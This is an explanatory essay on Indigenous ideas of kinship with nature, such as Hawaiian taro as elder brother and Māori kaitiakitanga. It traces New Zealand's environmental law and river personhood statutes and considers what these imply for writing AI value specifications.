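# Indigenous ideas of kinship with nature as a source of values for AI

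## What does it mean to call a river or a mountain a relative?

Many Indigenous peoples count rivers, mountains, plants or animals among their relatives and believe they have obligations to them, much as people elsewhere believe they have obligations to a parent or a brother. Which beings count as relatives, and what people owe them, varies a good deal. The best-known case in Hawaiʻi is taro, the starchy staple crop that Hawaiians call kalo.

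Wākea, the sky father, and Hoʻohōkūkalani, who adorned the heavens with stars, had a stillborn son. They buried him on the east side of their house, and the first taro plant grew from the spot. Their second son lived, and they named him Hāloa after his brother. Kumukahi's *Hāloa*, a page in an online guide to Hawaiian culture, sets out what each brother owes the other. The taro, as the elder, feeds the younger. The younger grows taro, looks after the land and water it needs, eats it and does not waste it. Hawaiians descend from the human Hāloa and so inherit his side of the arrangement. (Eating the elder brother is part of the duty here, which already sets it apart from a rule against harming.)

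This kinship comes with specific manners. Families eat poi, a paste of pounded taro, from a shared bowl. The Hawaiian scholar Mary Kawena Pukui, quoted by Kumukahi, recorded that nobody was to haggle, quarrel or discuss serious business while the bowl was open, because this displeased Hāloa. If a child mentioned work, an elder would warn that Hāloa would nullify it. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay on bringing AI systems into such circles of kinship, reports that Hawaiians still don't argue when poi is on the table. Edward Makahiapo Cashman, who directs a taro garden, has his workers wash their hands before planting. "These are our kūpuna [ancestors and elders]," he told Honolulu Magazine's *The Essential Guide to Taro*. A speaker from Heʻeia, on Oʻahu, recalls in an interview for Pacific Worlds that some growers called their taro good whatever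 its quality, since a plant that people badmouth will not take care of them.

The account had uses besides teaching care for plants. Several of the sayings that Kumukahi collects reserve descent from Hāloa for high chiefs, and praise one chief as so sacred that people hold their breath in dread. Tellers also disagree about whom the kinship includes. Kumukahi describes Hāloa as the first Hawaiian, but the nineteenth-century Hawaiian historian David Malo called him the ancestor of all the peoples of the earth, in a passage that Images of Old Hawaiʻi reproduces. In Malo's version, taro is the elder brother of all people, not only of Hawaiians.

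### Relatives and persons

Accounts like this one go with what scholars call a relational ontology, the view that beings are what they are through their relations. In the Hāloa account, being the elder brother is part of what taro is, so the question of how to treat it starts from who it is to you. On the more familiar view, taro is first a plant with certain properties, which somebody may then own, eat or grow fond of. A kinship duty is an obligation to a being because it is one's relative, by descent, shared place or long reciprocity.

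Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, have a detailed account of this kinship in whakapapa, the genealogy that links people, ancestors, land, waters and other beings in lines of descent. The Māori elder Apirana Ngata, quoted in the New Zealand encyclopedia Te Ara, described it as "the process of laying one thing upon another", with the founding ancestors at the bottom and each generation in order above them. A recital can begin with the origin of the universe and its first parents and continue through mountains, mists, ferns and lizards to living people. According to *Papa*, Te Ara's entry on land, the genealogies also classify plants, fish and rocks, so they partly serve as a taxonomy, but one that includes the person reciting it.

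Descent is only one way people can be related to non-humans. The American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell (1960) described another in *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, based on his fieldwork with Ojibwe people around the Berens River in Canada. He coined the term "other-than-human person", which now covers any non-human being, such as a river, animal or mountain, that people address and treat as a person. His clearest evidence is the word "grandfather", which the Ojibwe used for both human and other-than-human persons. An old man who names a child also passes on a blessing that he received in a dream from other-than-human grandfathers. Both kinds of grandfather can share power with a grandchild and impose a taboo in return. Anthropologists would record the human grandfathers when studying Ojibwe social organisation and the others when studying Ojibwe religion, a division the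 Ojibwe themselves did not make.

Stones are grammatically animate in Ojibwe, so Hallowell once asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and answered, "No! But some are." Hallowell took this to mean that the Ojibwe had no doctrine about stones, but left open the possibility that a stone could be alive, which Europeans rule out in advance, and let experience decide each case. The same man said he had watched a large round stone roll behind his father during a ceremony, but people credited the movement to his father's power rather than to the stone's own will.

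This is a moral outlook because all persons, human or not, have obligations to one another. Ojibwe hunters killed animals to live, but the "masters" of each species, who were persons too, expected proper treatment of the dead. Hunters might have to throw the bones into water, or perform a ritual for a bear. A hunter who neglected this, or who was needlessly cruel, could expect the masters to withhold game until he starved. The religious-studies scholar Graham Harvey (2017), in *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, concludes that beings, including humans, become persons by acting properly toward others. Harvey adds that these relationships are not always harmonious, since persons may compete with or eat one another.

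Robin Wall Kimmerer, a botanist and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, came to similar ideas through grammar. In *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013), she says she nearly gave up on learning her grandfather's language when she found a dictionary entry for a verb meaning "to be a bay". Then she realized that the verb treats being a bay as something the water is doing for now and could stop doing to become a stream or a waterfall. She calls this the grammar of animacy. In English, it would be insulting to say of a grandmother that "it is making soup", and Potawatomi speakers also avoid speaking of plants, animals, rocks, water and places as "it". They ask "who is that being?" of an apple and "what is it?" of a table. In an essay for Orion, she adds that they use one verb for hearing a blue jay and another for hearing an airplane.

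Grammar alone probably cannot support so strong a conclusion. Hallowell noted that "kettle" and "pipe" are animate nouns in Ojibwe, a close relative of Potawatomi. Lewis and colleagues mention that in Plains Cree, another language in the family, a record player is animate while a radio and a television set are not. It would be odd to infer from this that people have special duties to record players. Hallowell thought speakers did not reflect on the category at all, and he gave more weight to what people did and what they said they had experienced. Kimmerer's argument is stronger as advice about how to pay attention to nature. She teaches her students the Latin names of plants along with a habit of speaking about the woods as a neighbourhood.

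The Dakota writer and lawyer Vine Deloria Jr. divided respect for such neighbours into two attitudes, in a passage that the philosopher Jim Cheney quotes in *The Moral Epistemology of First Nations Stories* (2002). The first is that people and their communities accept self-discipline so that they act responsibly toward other forms of life. The second is that they try to establish communication and covenants with those other forms of life, on terms agreeable to both. Deloria gave an example of a covenant in an interview with the American magazine The Sun. Three sisters came to the Seneca and offered to become plants and feed them, in return for ceremonies that would help the sisters thrive. The sisters became beans, corn and squash.

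The second attitude asks for much more than the first, because a covenant needs another party who could have refused, while anyone can practise restraint toward a thing that has no say. "Duty" may also not be quite the right word for either attitude. In a discussion that Cheney cites, Carol Geddes described the Tlingit idea of respect as less like a moral law and more like awareness.

### Whose ideas these are

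The United Nations has no official definition of "Indigenous", even in its 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The main binding treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 of 1989, makes self-identification a fundamental criterion. UN bodies also look for continuity with societies that held a territory before invasion or colonisation, a distinct language, culture or institutions, and a position outside the dominant part of the national society. The usual UN estimate is about 476 million people in some 90 countries. These criteria don't require any belief about rivers or stones, and Indigenous peoples share no common doctrine about them. Lewis and colleagues, who draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, say that none of them speaks for a community and that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing.

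Indigenous peoples differ in how they regard stones. The grandfather of Suzanne Kite, the Lakota co-author of that essay, held stones in his hand and called them ancestors who would speak through him. For the Yukaghir of Siberia, animals, trees and rivers are people, but the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology reports that stones, skis and food products are not, because they lack the kind of soul that would let them move and show signs of life. A Yukaghir meal therefore has a different standing from a Hawaiian bowl of poi. Many Indigenous peoples see nature as kin, but that generalization is too broad to settle how someone should treat a particular stone.

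### Three readings of a kinship claim

A listener can take "The river is my ancestor" literally, as a metaphor, or as a guide to how to act, and each reading has Indigenous defenders.

On the literal reading, the river is a living being and the speaker really is its descendant. This requires a living universe, an idea Deloria defends most firmly. He told The Sun that Indians obtain knowledge from birds, animals, rivers and mountains, and that a plant may appear in a dream and explain how to prepare it. He compared seeding clouds with chemicals to commanding a slave, and asking the spirits for rain to asking a friend for help. His interviewer, the writer Derrick Jensen, later reported in an essay for Common Dreams (2009) that essentially every traditional Indigenous person he had spoken with said the basic difference between them and Westerners is that even the most open Westerners treat listening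 to nature as a metaphor. This is a sympathetic writer's recollection and not a survey, but it still gives outsiders a reason to be slow to assume that the speaker meant a metaphor.

Sometimes the kinship is understood as a metaphor. Kamehameha Schools, which educates Native Hawaiian children, uses that word for the idea that land and taro are the elder siblings of the Hawaiian people, citing the Hawaiian historian Lilikalā Kameʻeleihiwa for the account. The schools' text still derives both care and love for the land from the story. But a metaphor does not create an obligation by itself, so the respect has to rest on something else, presumably the fact that taro and land keep people alive.

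The practical reading is about what calling a river a relative is for, and leaves open what the river is. Cheney defends it by drawing on the Choctaw philosopher Lee Hester, who describes the Native attitude to belief as a kind of agnosticism about how well one's beliefs match the world. Choctaw speakers add endings to a sentence to show, for instance, whether they saw something themselves or heard it from someone else. Academics who ask an elder for a statement of how things are tend to get a long story from the elder's life. As Hester puts it, "You can learn much even if you believe little." Te Ara's description of whakapapa as ways by which people come into relationship with the world is close to this reading.

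Cheney also uses Deloria to support the practical reading, treating the living universe as a method for finding one's way rather than a thesis about what exists. This is hard to reconcile with the interview, because saying that ceremonies bring rain is a claim about what causes rain. Cheney, who is not Native, concedes that his use of these ideas has probably transformed them. Hallowell's old man doesn't fit neatly into either reading, since he had no theory of stones but had seen one move. Most likely people differ within each community, and the same person may mean different things at a ceremony and in a classroom.

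The choice between the three readings often makes no difference to everyday conduct, because a farmer can wash his hands before planting on any of them. It matters when a duty is burdensome and somebody asks for a reason to fulfil it. If a dam would ruin the river, the reason against building it is, on the literal reading, that it would wrong the river itself. On the metaphorical reading, the reason is the harm to the people who depend on the river and honour it, and on the practical reading, it is the loss of a way of living that kept people and river well. Outsiders can accept the practical reading without changing their beliefs. This makes it attractive to them, which is also a reason to check that the speaker holds it.

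### Which beings count

Philosophers discuss the wrong to the river as a question of moral standing, which a being has if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Sentientism is the view that only beings capable of experience have moral standing, so a sentientist can object to the dam on behalf of the fish and the villagers, but not the water. Other Western philosophers say nature has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its usefulness to others, but a river can have intrinsic value without being anyone's relative.

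Companies that build AI systems take a position on this, even if they don't mean to. An AI value specification consists of the documents, data and training procedures that developers use to set what an AI system should value and how it should act. Typically a developer writes down principles (OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's a constitution), has people or other models grade sample answers, and trains the system to produce more of the answers that score well. At each step somebody decides whose interests a good answer takes into account. If a landowner asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to divert a stream, it might mention water law, the neighbours downstream and perhaps the fish. Whether it also mentions that a community nearby regards the stream as an ancestor depends on those decisions, and if nobody considered the matter, the system will probably treat the stream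 as a supply of water. Adding streams to a list of beings that count would not be enough. In Kumukahi's account, taro is an elder brother to Hawaiians but not to everyone, and a chatbot has no genealogy from which to work out whose relative it is.

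## What is kaitiakitanga, and does "guardianship" translate it?

Kaitiakitanga is the Māori practice and duty of caring for the places and beings to which a group is related. The usual English translation is "guardianship". New Zealand's Parliament put the word into the country's main environmental law in 1991. Until Parliament replaced that law in September 2026, councils and judges with no family tie to a harbour or a hill had to consider what its relatives owed it. An AI developer who wrote a kinship duty into a model's principles would be attempting something similar, and would probably run into some of the same problems.

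### From taniwha to people

The verb tiaki means to guard, protect or tend. The prefix kai- makes it kaitiaki, a person who does this, and the suffix -tanga names the whole activity, roughly as "-ship" does in English. Muru-Lanning, Mills and colleagues (2022) analyse the word this way in *Te Ora a Ururoa*, an article on the people who defend four New Zealand harbours. They accept guardianship, stewardship, nursing and trusteeship as possible translations, but add that the Māori word also involves wider obligations, rights and spiritual ideas.

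In older usage, a kaitiaki was usually not human. The minister and scholar Māori Marsden had in mind gods, taniwha (powerful beings that often live in lakes, rivers or the sea) and others that belonged to a particular place and its people. These guardians looked after both the people and the place, though a taniwha can also have a harmful influence.

People also had duties to the place, but no separate word for them. Mere Roberts and four co-authors explained why in a 1995 article on Māori perspectives on conservation. Before Europeans arrived, they wrote, Māori did not regard the natural environment as something separate that people might relate to or protect. Looking after a shellfish bed was simply tikanga, the correct way of doing things. New Zealand's Law Commission similarly described kaitiakitanga in 2001 as a recently coined term for an idea that Māori had taken for granted. "Coined"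 is a little strong, because the word appears in writing from the 1840s, but its use for human care of the environment is newer.

That use dates from the 1980s. Muru-Lanning and colleagues write that Māori activists took up the word for their own work as part of campaigns to defend their lands and waters. They cite two scholars for this, one of them the anthropologist Merata Kawharu, whose 2000 article treats kaitiakitanga as a "socio-environmental ethic". The change seems to have begun with Nganeko Minhinnick of the Ngāti Te Ata tribe, who spent decades fighting the pollution of the Manukau Harbour in Auckland. Her submissions use the word in both senses. In one, the guardian of the harbour is the tribe's taniwha, Te Rua Kaiwhare, and in another the guardians are the hapū (kin groups) who live around it.

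Minhinnick was also one of Roberts's co-authors, so a standard scholarly account of the word comes partly from the person who did most to change its use. This is only a weak objection to the account, which claims that an old duty acquired a new name, because Minhinnick was well placed to know. But it is a reason not to assume the older word meant everything a modern environmentalist might mean by guardianship.

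### Closing a bay and opening it again

Kaitiakitanga works together with other ideas, including mauri, mana and tapu. Mauri is the life force of a being, whether or not a biologist would call that being alive. Harbours have mauri, and kaitiaki work to uphold it. In the traditions of the Tainui people, a chief's daughter named Whakaotirangi carried the mauri of their ancestral canoe on its voyage to New Zealand, in the form of a treasured object. Mana is authority, prestige or power. People draw it from their ancestors and the gods, and add to it through what they do for their group. Mana over land includes the land's own ability to produce food. Tapu is spiritual restriction. A burial ground is under long-term tapu, which limits who may go there and what they may do.

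A rāhui is a temporary closure that draws on all of these ideas. At Pukerua Bay, north of Wellington, the Ngāti Toa tribe placed a rāhui on taking seafood so that the local fishery could recover, according to Te Ara's *Kaitiakitanga today*. In this kind of closure, people first notice that the bay is producing less, a sign that its mauri is weak. A group with mana there then bans gathering seafood, and the place or the activity becomes tapu. When the bay has recovered, those with the authority to close it lift the restriction. Ngāti Toa arranged the closure with the local residents' association, presumably because a rāhui works only if the people who might break it accept the authority behind it, and many residents of the suburb would otherwise have no reason to.

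Kaitiakitanga, like the Hawaiian duty to taro, assumes that people will go on eating what they care for. Lifting a rāhui is as much a part of the practice as imposing one. A rāhui could stop all harvest, but rarely did so permanently. The Environment Guide's *Legislation*, a page for people who work with New Zealand's environmental laws, describes conflicts between tribes and the Department of Conservation over marine reserves, which ban all harvest permanently. Under the fisheries regulations, kaitiaki even have a formal role in issuing permits for customary food gathering. The guide adds that non-Māori managers tend to miss this side of kaitiakitanga because they mostly encounter it when a tribe is opposing a development, and so they mistake it for a form of conservation.

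### What the English words leave out

Kaitiakitanga is very different from stewardship. A steward looks after property for an owner, who chooses the steward, can replace them, and may not care whether they have any connection with the estate. The Environment Guide's *What is kaitiakitanga?* reproduces a description that the Aquaculture Steering Group wrote for a reform of marine farming law. In that description, the duties of kaitiaki don't depend on ownership. A tribe might own a small percentage of a region's marine farming space and still be responsible, as kaitiaki, for the whole area. The duties come from whakapapa, so the kaitiaki is a member of the family and not a manager placed over it. Kaitiaki also cannot delegate their responsibilities or give them up, whereas a steward can resign or hand the work to a contractor.

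"Stewardship" therefore suggests an owner in the background, a manager above nature and a job open to any suitable applicant. Muru-Lanning and colleagues are more concerned about a further omission, which "guardianship" shares. When Māori speak of kaitiakitanga, they mean authority as well as responsibility. Robert Mahuta, who spoke for the Tainui tribes in the Manukau case of the mid-1980s, told the Waitangi Tribunal that the key issues were "control and guardianship". (The Tribunal hears Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British.)

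Officials were much more interested in guardianship than in control. Mahuta had proposed a body of kaitiaki for the harbour, citing a precedent non-Māori would recognise, the official Guardians of Lakes Manapouri and Te Anau. The government liked the idea, but Ngāti Te Ata soon noticed that this enthusiasm was crowding out discussion of who owned and controlled the harbour, and nobody ever set up the body. By 1987 the Ministry for the Environment accepted in a paper that guardians and kaitiaki differed in major ways and that merging them might be inappropriate. Muru-Lanning and colleagues think that central and local government still tend to treat "kaitiaki" as a convenient Māori word for a stakeholder, someone they can ask for time and expertise without paying or giving up power.

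There is still a good case for "guardianship". To guard is one of the meanings of tiaki, and Minhinnick and Mahuta chose the English word themselves. Minhinnick had spent decades appealing to environmental laws that couldn't take cultural values into account, and a term officials could recognise helped make it possible for courts to consider Māori concerns. "Guardianship" is also a better translation than "stewardship", because a child's guardian doesn't own the child, is often a relative, and owes the duty to the child rather than to a third party. Te Ahukaramū Charles Royal, who wrote the Te Ara entry, thinks the concept also benefits non-Māori by letting them reflect on kinship with nature and how the idea might be useful to them. A Māori broadcaster has since written a kaitiakitanga licence for data.

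Guardians usually look after someone younger or weaker, such as a child, but a mountain or river generally comes earlier in the genealogy than the people who care for it, and its taniwha may be guarding them. Caring for an elderly parent who still has opinions about how you live is probably a closer comparison. "Guardianship" seems acceptable as a first translation if whoever uses it also explains who the guardians are and that they have a say in what happens. Without that explanation, the word tends to lose both points, as the drafting of the 1991 law shows.

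### Two definitions

The Resource Management Act 1991 governed most decisions about land, water and air in New Zealand. The drafters had agreed to let local Māori define kaitiakitanga for themselves. According to Muru-Lanning and colleagues, the Minister of Māori Affairs, Winston Peters, obtained a definition from his ministry at the last minute, and it went into the Act. The Act defined kaitiakitanga as "the exercise of guardianship", which in relation to a resource included an "ethic of stewardship based on the nature of the resource itself". Morris Te Whiti Love, who was central to the discussions on the reform, said that nobody had consulted on this wording and called it "a bit of a mouthful and perhaps a little confusing".

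The definition also didn't mention Māori, so on a literal reading a regional council or a fishing club could exercise kaitiakitanga by looking after a river well. Parliament corrected this in 1997 by defining kaitiakitanga as guardianship "by the tangata whenua of an area", meaning the people of that place, "in accordance with tikanga Maori". The new definition still included "the ethics of stewardship".

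Under the 1991 definition, officials could study a resource and decide for themselves what good stewardship of it required. Under the 1997 version, they had to find out who the tangata whenua were and ask them, because the answer depended on particular people and their customary law, which officials could not look up in the Act. This is probably the better kind of definition for a duty that varies from place to place, because it identifies who knows the answer instead of trying to summarise it in a sentence. The Act still left out authority, however, because the select committee rejected supporters' attempt to include the word rangatiratanga, or chiefly authority.

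### What "particular regard" amounted to

The Act gave decision-makers three duties toward Māori. Section 6(e) required them to "recognise and provide for" the relationship of Māori with their ancestral lands, waters and sacred places, section 7(a) to "have particular regard to" kaitiakitanga, and section 8 to "take into account" the principles of the Treaty. On the ordinary meaning of the words, decision-makers can have particular regard to something and still decide against it, provided they have considered it properly.

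Officials and courts often decided against kaitiakitanga, and Ihumātao, on the southern shore of the Manukau Harbour, is a painful example. In 1863 the Crown evicted the Māori who lived there for refusing to swear allegiance to Queen Victoria. It confiscated 445 hectares in 1865 and granted the land to a settler family the next year. In 2012 the family and others challenged the local council, which had declined to zone the land for urban development. The local Māori groups supported the council. The Environment Court accepted that keeping the land undeveloped "might indeed provide for Māori and heritage values", but held that this would not meet the owners' needs, and allowed the development. A construction company, Fletcher Building, later bought the land for housing. A group of young Māori relatives, most of them women, lost a further appeal, and in 2019 they occupied the site.

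Muru-Lanning and colleagues blame property law more than environmental law. The tribes' relationship with Ihumātao did not weaken when the land acquired a legal owner in 1866, but under the Act that relationship was one of many considerations, including the owner's rights. By the time of the ruling in 2012, the improved definition had been in force for 15 years, and it made no evident difference to the result. Ihumātao suggests that how faithfully the law describes kaitiakitanga matters less than how strongly the rule binds the person deciding and what that person has to weigh against it. Much of the debate about translation assumes instead that a more faithful account would lead to better decisions.

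The duty to have "particular regard" to kaitiakitanga achieved some things, but mostly it gave kaitiaki a chance to be heard. Many tribes set up their own resource management units after 1991, and most public agencies came to accept that they had to respond to them. According to the Environment Guide, developers gained a better appreciation of kaitiakitanga, though few mainstream environmental managers could describe it beyond quoting the statutory definition. The Act also had a stronger provision, which let councils transfer functions to a tribal authority. A Ministry for the Environment paper for an earlier attempt at reform counted only one use of it since 1991. The ministry also found that Māori had lacked money to take part in planning, and that Treaty settlements (one of which lies behind the Whanganui River statute) had done more than the Act to make Māori partners in decisions.

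### The replacement of 2026

Two laws replaced the Resource Management Act on 29 September 2026, the date of royal assent listed on the New Zealand Parliament's page for the *Natural Environment Bill*. The Planning Act covers how people use and develop land, and the Natural Environment Act covers natural resources and pollution.

Kaitiakitanga has lost its central place in the legislation. The responsible ministry's summaries, *Natural Environment Act 2026* and *Planning Act 2026*, list each Act's goals, and neither list includes the word. The Spinoff reported that the Bills also dropped the old Act's requirement that decision-makers have particular regard to kaitiakitanga. The word may survive in a narrower provision, but that would not restore a general duty to consider what the kaitiaki of a harbour think it needs.

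Both Acts instead include a goal of providing for "Māori interests" through Māori participation in developing national rules and regional plans, the identification and protection of sites of significance to Māori, and the development and protection of identified Māori land. An omission from the goals matters more than it would have under the old Act. The government designed the system as a funnel, according to the explanatory note to New Zealand Legislation's *Planning Bill*. The goals limit what national rules may cover, the national rules limit the regional plans, and the plans limit what anyone can raise about a particular project, so a consideration left out of the goals is hard to bring back later.

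Protecting sites is also an awkward substitute for protecting relationships. A council can map a burial ground and set rules for it, but the old section 6(e) protected a relationship. Kaitiakitanga, as the Aquaculture Steering Group described it, makes no distinction between land and sea, let alone between a significant site and the water flowing past it. The law firm Anderson Lloyd warned in *Considering the way forward* that the Bills could limit Māori cultural interests to physical sites and exclude relational and wider spiritual effects. Under a relational ontology, this would remove most of the duty's content.

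The government's case is mainly about certainty and cost. Ministers argue that the old Act was slow, expensive and poor at protecting the environment. Officials estimate that the reform could remove about 45 per cent of the applications the Act required, or 15,000 to 22,000 a year. The New Zealand Government's *Better planning for growth and environment* (2026) favours a specific goal and a defined role for iwi in making plans over "broad, open-ended Treaty provisions". On this view, Māori gain by being involved early, when the important choices are still open, and everyone gains from not arguing about the same questions at each application.

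The old Act's record lends this some support. Its open-ended duty had mostly produced hearings, which kaitiaki often lost. But ministers then also withdrew more specific arrangements that tribes were starting to use. These were Mana Whakahono ā Rohe, agreements in which a council and local iwi or hapū set down how they will work together on resource management. The Bills as introduced would have carried existing agreements, and those that iwi had already initiated, into the new system. Eight agreements existed at that point. Councils and iwi agreed or initiated several dozen more within months, and in July 2026 Cabinet decided that none would carry over. Councils may instead sign new, "narrowly scoped" participation agreements. Ministers said they were concerned at how fast the old agreements were multiplying. A wish for clearly defined roles doesn't explain the decision well, because the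 agreements were meant to define roles.

Simpson Grierson, another law firm, compared the rest of the Bills with the old Act after the select committee stage. The Bills dropped the Act's express powers to transfer functions to iwi authorities and to make joint management agreements with them. Each committee drawing up a regional plan would need a member with knowledge of the Māori world, though not necessarily a Māori member. Landowners could claim relief if a planning rule protected a Māori site on their land, so a council might have to pay compensation for listing a burial ground even if its location was already common knowledge. Some changes would give Māori more control. For example, groups that hold customary title to a stretch of coast would gain a right to grant or refuse permission for certain activities that would otherwise need no consent, which is closer to authority than anything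 "particular regard" provided.

Māori critics have mostly objected to the loss of the general duties. The Spinoff reported that Tina Porou, a Māori environmental expert, told the select committee that tribes had negotiated their Treaty settlements on the legal foundation of sections 6(e), 7(a) and 8. The new law requires the settlements to be upheld, but that is hard to do when a settlement relies on provisions of the old Act that no longer exist, and Simpson Grierson expects the requirement to be challenging to apply. Tribes that have not yet settled have less legal protection. Te Ao Māori News (2025) compared the government's promise of more involvement "upfront" with the text of the Bill and found mostly consultation and high-level goals. Te Pāti Māori, the Māori party in Parliament, called the decision to scrap the agreements another significant erosion of Treaty-based partnership (Tukaki,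 2026, *Te Pāti Māori Condemns Move to Scrap Mana Whakahono ā Rohe Agreements*). The Labour Party promised during the 2026 election campaign to restore them.

The old Act will stay in use for some time. Councils kept processing consents under it after the new laws received assent, with transitional arrangements due a month later. The government intends the new system to be fully working by 2030, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand passes legislation for new resource management system* (2026).

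## What changed when New Zealand made a forest, a river and a mountain legal persons?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, so they can own buildings and sue tenants. New Zealand's Parliament has also given it to three places: Te Urewera, a forested highland in the North Island, in 2014; the Whanganui River in 2017; and Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast, along with the peaks around it, in 2025. All three laws came out of settlements of Māori claims against the Crown (the New Zealand state) under the Treaty of Waitangi. Under general environmental law, kaitiaki could usually get a hearing but might still lose. The settlements gave each place legal status and named the people who would speak for it.

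### What the Crown was settling

Te Urewera, the homeland of the Tūhoe iwi (tribe), became a national park in 1954. Sixty years later, Tūhoe still had no formally recognised status in relation to it, as the Parliamentary Counsel Office (2013) acknowledged in a disclosure statement for the *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill*. Giving Tūhoe ownership would have broken with a long-standing Crown policy against returning conservation land to iwi, according to *Tūhoe-Crown settlement*, by the Māori legal scholar Jacinta Ruru (2014). Making Te Urewera a legal person avoided this problem. The bill's explanatory note (New Zealand Parliament, 2013) describes personhood as an alternative to Crown ownership, under which Te Urewera would "effectively own itself". A companion statute dealt with Tūhoe's historical claims.

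The Whanganui claims were about a river that the Crown had taken over in stages. New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* contains a long list of the Crown's admissions. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed eel and lamprey weirs so that steamboats could pass, and some of the people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 law deemed the beds of all navigable rivers to have always belonged to the Crown. Whanganui iwi fought over ownership of the bed in the courts and before a royal commission from 1938 to 1962. English law required them to claim title to the riverbed, although they saw the river as a whole. The Crown later diverted the headwaters for the Tongariro hydroelectric scheme without consulting Whanganui iwi. The settlement covers claims about the river arising from what the Crown did or failed to do before 21 September 1992,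 and it is final, so no court or tribunal can reopen those claims.

The Taranaki case began with war. In 1865 the Crown confiscated 1.2 million acres, including the mountain, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*. In 1880 the Crown wrongly told a commission on Māori land grievances that the mountain was already a forest reserve, so the commission did not recommend returning any land within six miles of the peak. When the Crown noticed the mistake, it made the mountain a forest reserve instead of correcting the record. In 1978 it promoted a law that gave the mountain back to a Māori trust board and immediately returned it to the Crown as a national park. The 2025 Act provides redress for the mountain shared by the region's eight iwi, which already had their own settlement bodies.

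### Who speaks for each place

A board acts for Te Urewera, approving its management plan, making bylaws and granting permits. Under the *Te Urewera Act 2014*, Tūhoe's trustees and government ministers appointed four members each for the first three years. Since then Tūhoe have appointed six and the Minister of Conservation three. Members must strive for unanimity on some decisions, including the management plan, which slightly limits the power of the Tūhoe majority.

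Two people, who together hold an office called Te Pou Tupua, speak for the Whanganui River. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other after consulting colleagues. The two sides then jointly appoint both for three years. Each side must be satisfied that its nominee has the mana and skills for the job. A small advisory group supports them. A strategy group of up to 17 members, Te Kōpuka, brings together iwi, councils, farmers, tourism interests and Genesis Energy, the power company that runs the Tongariro scheme.

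For Taranaki, the eight iwi's collective trust appoints four members of Te Tōpuni Kōkōrangi, and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs 75 per cent of those voting. If all eight vote, that is six votes, so neither side can pass a decision without at least two votes from the other.

These arrangements fit kinship imperfectly. A duty that comes from whakapapa belongs to descendants, but a Crown nominee to Te Pou Tupua need not descend from anyone on the river, and the Crown has just apologised to the river's people. But the statute requires both members to act in the river's interests once appointed, whoever nominated them, and to set up ways of reporting to the iwi and hapū. Parliament also gave an office, held by named people, the job of working out what the river needs in each case, rather than trying to write that down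 itself. AI developers who want to take such duties seriously would find this office much harder to copy than the wording about rivers, because a value specification can quote a principle without giving anybody authority over how a model applies it.

### The Whanganui statute, section by section

The settlement calls the river, as a legal person, Te Awa Tupua. Section 12 describes it as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with all its physical and metaphysical elements. This wording is unusual for a statute, but it has a practical purpose. The old litigation had split the river into bed, banks and water because English law dealt with each separately, whereas section 12 adopts the claimants' description of the river as a single whole.

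Section 13 sets out four values, called Tupua te Kawa:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
- It flows from the mountains to the sea as one whole.
- "I am the River and the River is me."
- The small and large streams that flow into one another form one river.

The saying in the third value comes closest to a kinship duty. Parliament explains it as meaning that the iwi and hapū of the river have an inalienable connection with it and a responsibility to it. The duty is therefore agent-relative (it depends on who you are), and it does not apply to a farmer with no Māori ancestry. The fourth value does include him, because it describes many communities working together for the river's health.

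Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person", which Te Pou Tupua exercises in its name. This provision made the news, but by itself it gives a council little guidance on how to handle an application.

Section 15 imposes duties of two strengths. Officials who prepare or change a regional or district plan under the Resource Management Act must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and the four values. When they decide on individual applications under that Act, they must have "particular regard" to them, the same phrase that had given kaitiakitanga so little protection at Ihumātao. Section 15 improves on the general law in two ways. Officials may treat the river's status and values as determining factors, so a council has a stronger legal basis for turning down an application mainly for the river's sake. Officials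 must also state in writing how they complied. But section 15 preserves whatever discretion they already had, and they must carry out these duties consistently with the purpose of the Act they are working under.

Under section 16, the statute does not limit existing private property rights in the river, affect anyone's rights to water, fish or plants, or change how other laws apply, unless it expressly provides otherwise. A later section transfers to Te Awa Tupua ownership of only the parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned, excluding roads, railway infrastructure and structures. Private owners keep their parts of the bed unless they agree to transfer them. Parts that had been national park or reserve immediately regained that status, and the conservation authorities kept their functions there. So although section 12 describes the river as indivisible, its bed still has several owners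 and managers, and separate rules govern the water.

### An application to take water

Suppose a farmer asks the regional council for consent to pump water from a stream that runs into the Whanganui. The application falls under the Resource Management Act, which councils still use during the change to the new planning system.

The council official must first check whether the statute applies. It does, because the definition of the river includes its tributaries and the lakes and wetlands connected to it. The official then looks at the regional plan, in which the council should already have provided for the river's status if it has changed the plan since 2017. When assessing the application, the official must have particular regard to that status, to the four values and to the river strategy that Te Kōpuka is responsible for writing. The official might report that the stream runs low in late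 summer, that a large take in those months would harm the life the river sustains, and that a lower limit from January to March would prevent this. The council could grant the consent with that limit, grant it without one, or refuse it. Any of these decisions could be lawful if the council has considered the matter properly and explained how it did so.

The farmer doesn't need Te Pou Tupua's permission, because the statute doesn't require it for using water, and "using" includes taking, damming and diverting. The statute leaves the council to decide whether Te Pou Tupua is an "affected person", which would give it a formal part in the process. Normally, once an affected person has approved an application in writing, the council ignores the effects on that person. But if Te Pou Tupua gives that approval on the river's behalf, the council must still consider every effect on the river.

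The law recognises that the trustees of Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the iwi's settlement body, have a greater interest in the river than the general public. They can make a submission on an application and speak at the hearing if there is one, but they gain no new right to be notified of the application. Councils may handle minor applications without notifying anyone, in which case there may be no hearing. When a council can choose whether to notify the trustees, it must take their special interest into account.

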